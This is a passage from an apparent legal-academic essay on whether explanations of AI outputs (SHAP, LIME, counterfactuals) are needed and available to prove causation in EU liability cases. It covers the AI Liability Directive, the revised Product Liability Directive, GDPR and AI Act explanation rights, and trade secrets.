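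The error rate is harder to establish because SHAP and LIME have no single error rate. Their accuracy depends on the model, the data and the question. An expert can still measure an error rate for the question in court. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes using standard statistics to turn the error rate in a test sample into a cautious upper limit on the true rate. Suppose an expert checks a local approximation on 1,000 randomly chosen past applications and finds that it wrongly predicts the effect of removing the flag in 50 of them. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a common formula, the expert can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 8.9%. But anyone who can carry out this check has access to the model and could instead rerun the claimant's application without the flag.

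As for general acceptance, banks widely use SHAP and LIME to examine their models, but that does not mean specialists accept them as proof of what would have happened without a particular input. *Daubert* tells judges to focus on an expert's method more than on the conclusions, so a judge might admit a sound SHAP analysis and leave the other side to point out that −0.20 is not the but-for effect.

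A party might also submit an explanation as software output, without an expert to defend it. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the text of a draft federal rule that would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence. In June 2026 the committee responsible sent the draft back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put any such rule more than three years away at the earliest.

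Many European courts weigh expert evidence more freely. A German civil judge usually appoints the expert and then decides how much the report proves, alongside everything else in the case. The *Daubert* questions are still useful there, but a weak answer makes the report less persuasive rather than inadmissible. This approach leaves room for partial explanations, but it relies on judges to notice when an approximation has gone wrong.

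### Causes without reasons

Even a perfectly faithful technique would face a philosophical objection. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that XAI does not reveal a model's reasons, because explaining someone's reasons involves more than finding what led to the decision. On one kind of view, reasons are mental states that cause an action and include an attitude about what counts in its favour. Graff sees no clear way for an opaque model's internal states to amount to such attitudes. On the other kind of view, giving someone's reasons means showing why the decision looked right from their perspective. That only makes sense if the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, which Graff argues opaque models lack.

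*From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* defends the view that Graff criticizes. It argues that a person who makes a decision with an AI system's help often needs an explanation of the system's recommendation to be properly responsible for the decision, and that explanations in terms of reasons are best for this purpose. Graff worries that people who think they have been given reasons will expect too much of XAI and may rely on it too heavily.

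The objection applies to some of Grozdanovski's language, since he wants explanations to reveal the "rationale" behind harmful decisions, but it is much weaker against his argument about causation. The loan applicant needs to show that the flag changed the score, and does not need to show that the model was hostile to their neighbourhood. Graff thinks XAI is better described as offering causal explanations, and the applicant has to prove causation. When reasons are legally relevant, such as why a loan officer trusted the score, they are the reasons of a person who can testify.

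A court does not need a complete explanation either. The flag made the difference if it lowered the applicant's score by at least 0.31, the amount by which they fell short of approval. Suppose an expert cannot isolate the flag's effect perfectly, but repeated tests put the reduction between 0.35 and 0.45. The finding is secure even though the expert does not know the exact figure or how the rest of the model works. If the tests gave a range from 0.25 to 0.45, an English judge could ask which side of 0.31 was more likely, while a German judge might remain unconvinced.

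This reply depends on somebody testing the explanation against the model. In Martens and colleagues' example, the lender could give the woman an accurate counterfactual about her income, job and loan, and she could not find the counterfactual about her sex unless she or her expert could also run the model.

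## Does EU law give litigants these explanations, or let them succeed without?

Grozdanovski describes three views of what people need to understand when an AI system harms someone. Experts on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, want to know how the system works. Litigants want to know why anyone trusted its output. In the Canadian case *Ewert*, for example, an Indigenous prisoner objected that the prison service relied on risk-assessment tools that nobody had validated for Indigenous people. The third view, which Grozdanovski attributes only to the EU legislature, is that people need to know whether developers and users met technical standards.

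Most of those standards come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. It imposes duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness. The duties cover areas such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD) in September 2022 for fault-based claims. Article 3 would have let a claimant ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. The court would have had to weigh the defendant's trade secrets. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

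Article 4 dealt with causation. A court would presume that the defendant's fault caused the system's output if three conditions held:

1. The defendant was at fault, meaning that it had breached a legal duty intended to prevent this kind of damage.
2. The fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
3. The claimant proved that the output led to the damage.

This would have helped the loan applicant show that the bank's or developer's breach made the system behave as it did, which an explanation of the existing model cannot do on its own. But the applicant would still have had to prove that the bank refused the loan because of the score rather than missing payslips.

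Grozdanovski thinks Articles 3 and 4 of the proposal contradict each other, because a court would presume fault under the first and then require the claimant to prove it under the second. He overstates the problem, since Article 4(1) expressly allowed claimants to rely on a fault that the court had presumed under Article 3. However, Article 4(2), on providers of high-risk systems, mentioned only breaches that the claimant had demonstrated, so the drafting left some doubt.

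He mainly objects that this evidence would show whether somebody complied with the AI Act, but not how the harmful output arose. A provider's records may show which data it used without showing that the system had come to associate ethnic minorities with a lower chance of finishing college. He calls that association "the actual cause of ethnic discrimination".

Article 3 of the proposal covered "relevant evidence" about the system, not only compliance documents. One court could have read that to include the model and its logs, and another could have read it more narrowly. Grozdanovski illustrates this with *Meister* (2012), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to information about the employer's recruitment. One national court might follow *Meister* and refuse disclosure about a hiring algorithm, while another might order it because the AI Act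 treats such systems as high-risk.

He also objects that the AILD neglected defendants, who had a right to rebut the presumption but no right to request evidence. A bank that bought its scoring system may understand it no better than the applicant. To show that its carelessness did not produce the score, the bank might need a post hoc explanation that it could produce only with the supplier's help.

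The AILD never became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and it approved the withdrawal on 16 July. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission said it foresaw no agreement. The Commission added that it would consider a new proposal or another approach.

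The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argued that it would have led to fragmented rules, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. Neither objected that it gave victims too little explanation. Its withdrawal leaves the loan applicant with national fault rules and discrimination law, but without the common rules on disclosure and causation that Grozdanovski found inadequate.

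### How the final product liability rules differ from the draft

Grozdanovski's article also criticises the draft of the revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD). The final version, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products put on the EU market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Its original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products marketed before that day, so neither would have covered a product launched on the 9th. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

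The 1985 directive still governs a robot sold before the deadline, even if the accident happens years later. If a member state misses the deadline, a victim there cannot enforce the new directive directly against a company, because directives do not impose obligations on private parties. The victim can only ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

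Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence that the defendant holds. A court can require the defendant to present it in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its provisions, the defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the available evidence.

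Article 9 partly provides the explanations Grozdanovski wants. A producer might have to turn a robot's raw logs into a readable timeline of the collision. But Article 9 does not clearly oblige a producer to generate a post hoc explanation, because that means running new tests on a model rather than compiling existing evidence. A claimant could argue that the model itself is relevant evidence and ask to have an expert test it.

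Article 9 also gives defendants a right to evidence, which Grozdanovski had found missing, but it covers only evidence that the claimant holds. The producer of the street-cleaning robot could ask the family for the damaged pushchair to check its brake. But it could not use Article 9 to make the supplier of the robot's vision system hand over a model, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

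His worry about differences between national courts also still partly applies. He describes both proposals as minimum harmonisation, whereas Article 3 of the final directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or looser rules. But national law still governs how specific a request for evidence must be.

Article 10 keeps the rule that the claimant must prove damage, defect and causation, and then eases it. A court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

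- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals include a product that lacks legally required logging.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Grozdanovski objects to the first presumption because a refusal to hand over documents proves nothing about the product. He compares it to concluding that someone who skips lunch has an eating disorder. But the presumption can be useful without being a good inference, since its purpose, according to the recitals, is to give defendants an incentive to disclose.

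Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. In complex cases, Article 10(4) also requires the court to presume the defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite disclosure, and shows that whatever is in doubt is likely. The final text omits the draft's further requirement to prove that the product contributed to the damage.

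Under Recital 48, a claimant can show excessive difficulties without explaining an AI system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. But according to the recital, the usual standard of proof, which often requires a high degree of probability, would be too demanding in such cases. A 60% chance may therefore be enough, although it would not normally satisfy a German judge under the formal rule.

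### Can a victim win without an explanation?

These rules support the main objection to Grozdanovski's argument, that victims can win compensation through strict liability and presumptions without anyone explaining the output. If the family in the pushchair accident sued the robot's producer under the new directive, the baby's injury and the damaged pushchair would both qualify for compensation. A court might well treat driving into a stationary pushchair as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. A collision is typical of a robot that fails to detect obstacles, so the court could presume causation too.

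The family would then no longer need to distinguish between several possible causes of the accident. The producer is liable for the defect whether a software update made the robot less cautious or the producer was slow to supply a fix. If vandals' stickers or a careless remote supervisor contributed to the accident along with the defect, Article 13 does not let the producer pay less for that reason.

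Courts could accept indirect proof even before the new directive. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15, 2017), a Frenchman developed multiple sclerosis soon after a course of hepatitis B vaccine. Medical research neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice held that a national court could still find a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence. This could include the short time between vaccination and illness, the absence of the disease in the patient's family, and a significant number of similar reports.

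The Court also held that national law could not treat causation as proved automatically whenever certain predetermined facts were present, because the claimant still had the burden of proof. Under this ruling, a judge in the robot case could consider a series of similar collisions and the lack of another plausible cause, but would not have to find for the family.

Grozdanovski also discusses *Boston Scientific* (2015), in which the Court went further on defect. The case concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from groups of devices with a potential defect. The Court held that every device in such a group could count as defective, without proof that the particular device had the defect. Grozdanovski doubts that this reasoning suits AI systems, because the same system may be biased when it screens asylum seekers and unbiased in other uses. He has a point about causation, since a flaw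 may not affect every output. But identical copies of a model share the same flaws, so if one copy is defective, it is reasonable to infer that the others are too.

Grozdanovski answers the objection by arguing that a presumption applies only once the claimant has proved the facts that trigger it. He advises courts to "presume less, prove more, and more effectively".

The first part of the answer is correct but limited. The family can prove a collision without knowing how the vision system works, but an explanation becomes important when the malfunction is less obvious and they must show that a defect was likely. The expert's discovery that the pushchair was missing from the robot's list of detected objects could then decide the case, even without explaining why the robot missed it.

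Grozdanovski's stronger reply is that defendants may need explanations too. Strict liability makes a producer pay even if it was not at fault, but only for accidents its product caused. If the pushchair's brake was off and it rolled into the robot's path, the producer should be able to rebut the presumptions. To do that, it may need to reconstruct what the robot detected and when. A producer that built the whole robot can investigate this itself, but one that bought the vision system may depend on a supplier that is unwilling to help, and could end up paying for the family's mistake.

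The new directive often makes the producer the party that most needs the explanation, and the producer is usually better placed to get one than the family. Grozdanovski's claim that a fair trial requires full explainability for both parties is therefore too strong for many product cases, although he is correct that a right to rebut is worth little without evidence.

Grozdanovski's fallback rule also works without an explanation of the output. Under this rule, if nobody proves that a human was behind the harm, whoever accepted the risk should pay. The loan applicant would need evidence of the system's general reputation and of what the developer or bank knew about it, but not of how it scored this application.

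The rule would be most useful in cases like the loan, which the revised PLD does not cover. But it would not make anyone liable for a new malfunction that nobody had reason to expect, because nobody would have knowingly accepted that risk. It also does not settle how to divide liability if both the developer and the bank accepted the risk. The revised PLD lets an injured person claim the full amount from any of several liable businesses, which can then divide the cost among themselves.

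### Other ways to obtain an explanation

The loan applicant may be able to get an explanation before suing. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that use their personal data, if those decisions are made without real human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *Schufa* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

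Grozdanovski read the GDPR as requiring both ad hoc and post hoc explanations. He cites Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi in support, but in their 2017 article they argued that the GDPR gives people no right to have an automated decision explained. The Court of Justice has since come closer to his position than to theirs.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent changes in their personal data would have changed the result.

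That is a counterfactual explanation, and it could be what the loan applicant needs. If the bank disclosed that the applicant would have scored 0.69 without the postcode flag, the applicant would know that the flag made the difference between refusal and approval. In a discrimination case, they could combine this with evidence about who lives in the flagged districts to try to shift the burden of proof to the bank. However, the right to an explanation doesn't include access to the model, so the applicant could not check whether the bank had chosen a convenient counterfactual or got it wrong.

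Article 86 of the AI Act gives a further right where other EU law does not already provide one. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the business or authority using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This can help when a loan officer made the final decision and the GDPR right does not apply. The explanation could show whether the officer refused the loan because of the score or because of the missing payslips, but Article 86 does not clearly require the bank to explain how the system calculated the score.

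It is unclear when applicants can start using Article 86. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July postponed obligations for many high-risk systems, including credit assessment systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different chapter from the main high-risk obligations. A bank could answer that the right depends on the high-risk category, whose rules the EU has postponed.

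### When the explanation is a trade secret

Trade secret protection can obstruct each of these routes. EU law protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A bank's scoring model could easily meet all three conditions.

Grozdanovski (2025), in *My AI, my code, my secret*, examined whether litigants could participate meaningfully in a trial under the AILD if legitimate secrecy kept critical evidence from them. He used AI liability cases from around the world and Court of Justice rulings to look for a balance between confidentiality and the information needed to resolve a case fairly. The article came out the same month the Commission announced its plan to withdraw the AILD, but the problem does not depend on the AILD.

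The revised PLD lets courts protect secrets while ordering disclosure. They can restrict access to documents and hearings to a few people, or release only redacted versions. Similarly, under the GDPR, *Dun & Bradstreet* requires a company that claims secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

How much these measures obstruct an explanation depends on what the court restricts. The applicant would learn nothing useful from a redacted description of the loan model that left out the postcode flag. If the court instead let an independent expert run the model in confidence, the expert could report, without revealing the rest of the formula, that removing the flag raised the score from 0.29 to 0.69.
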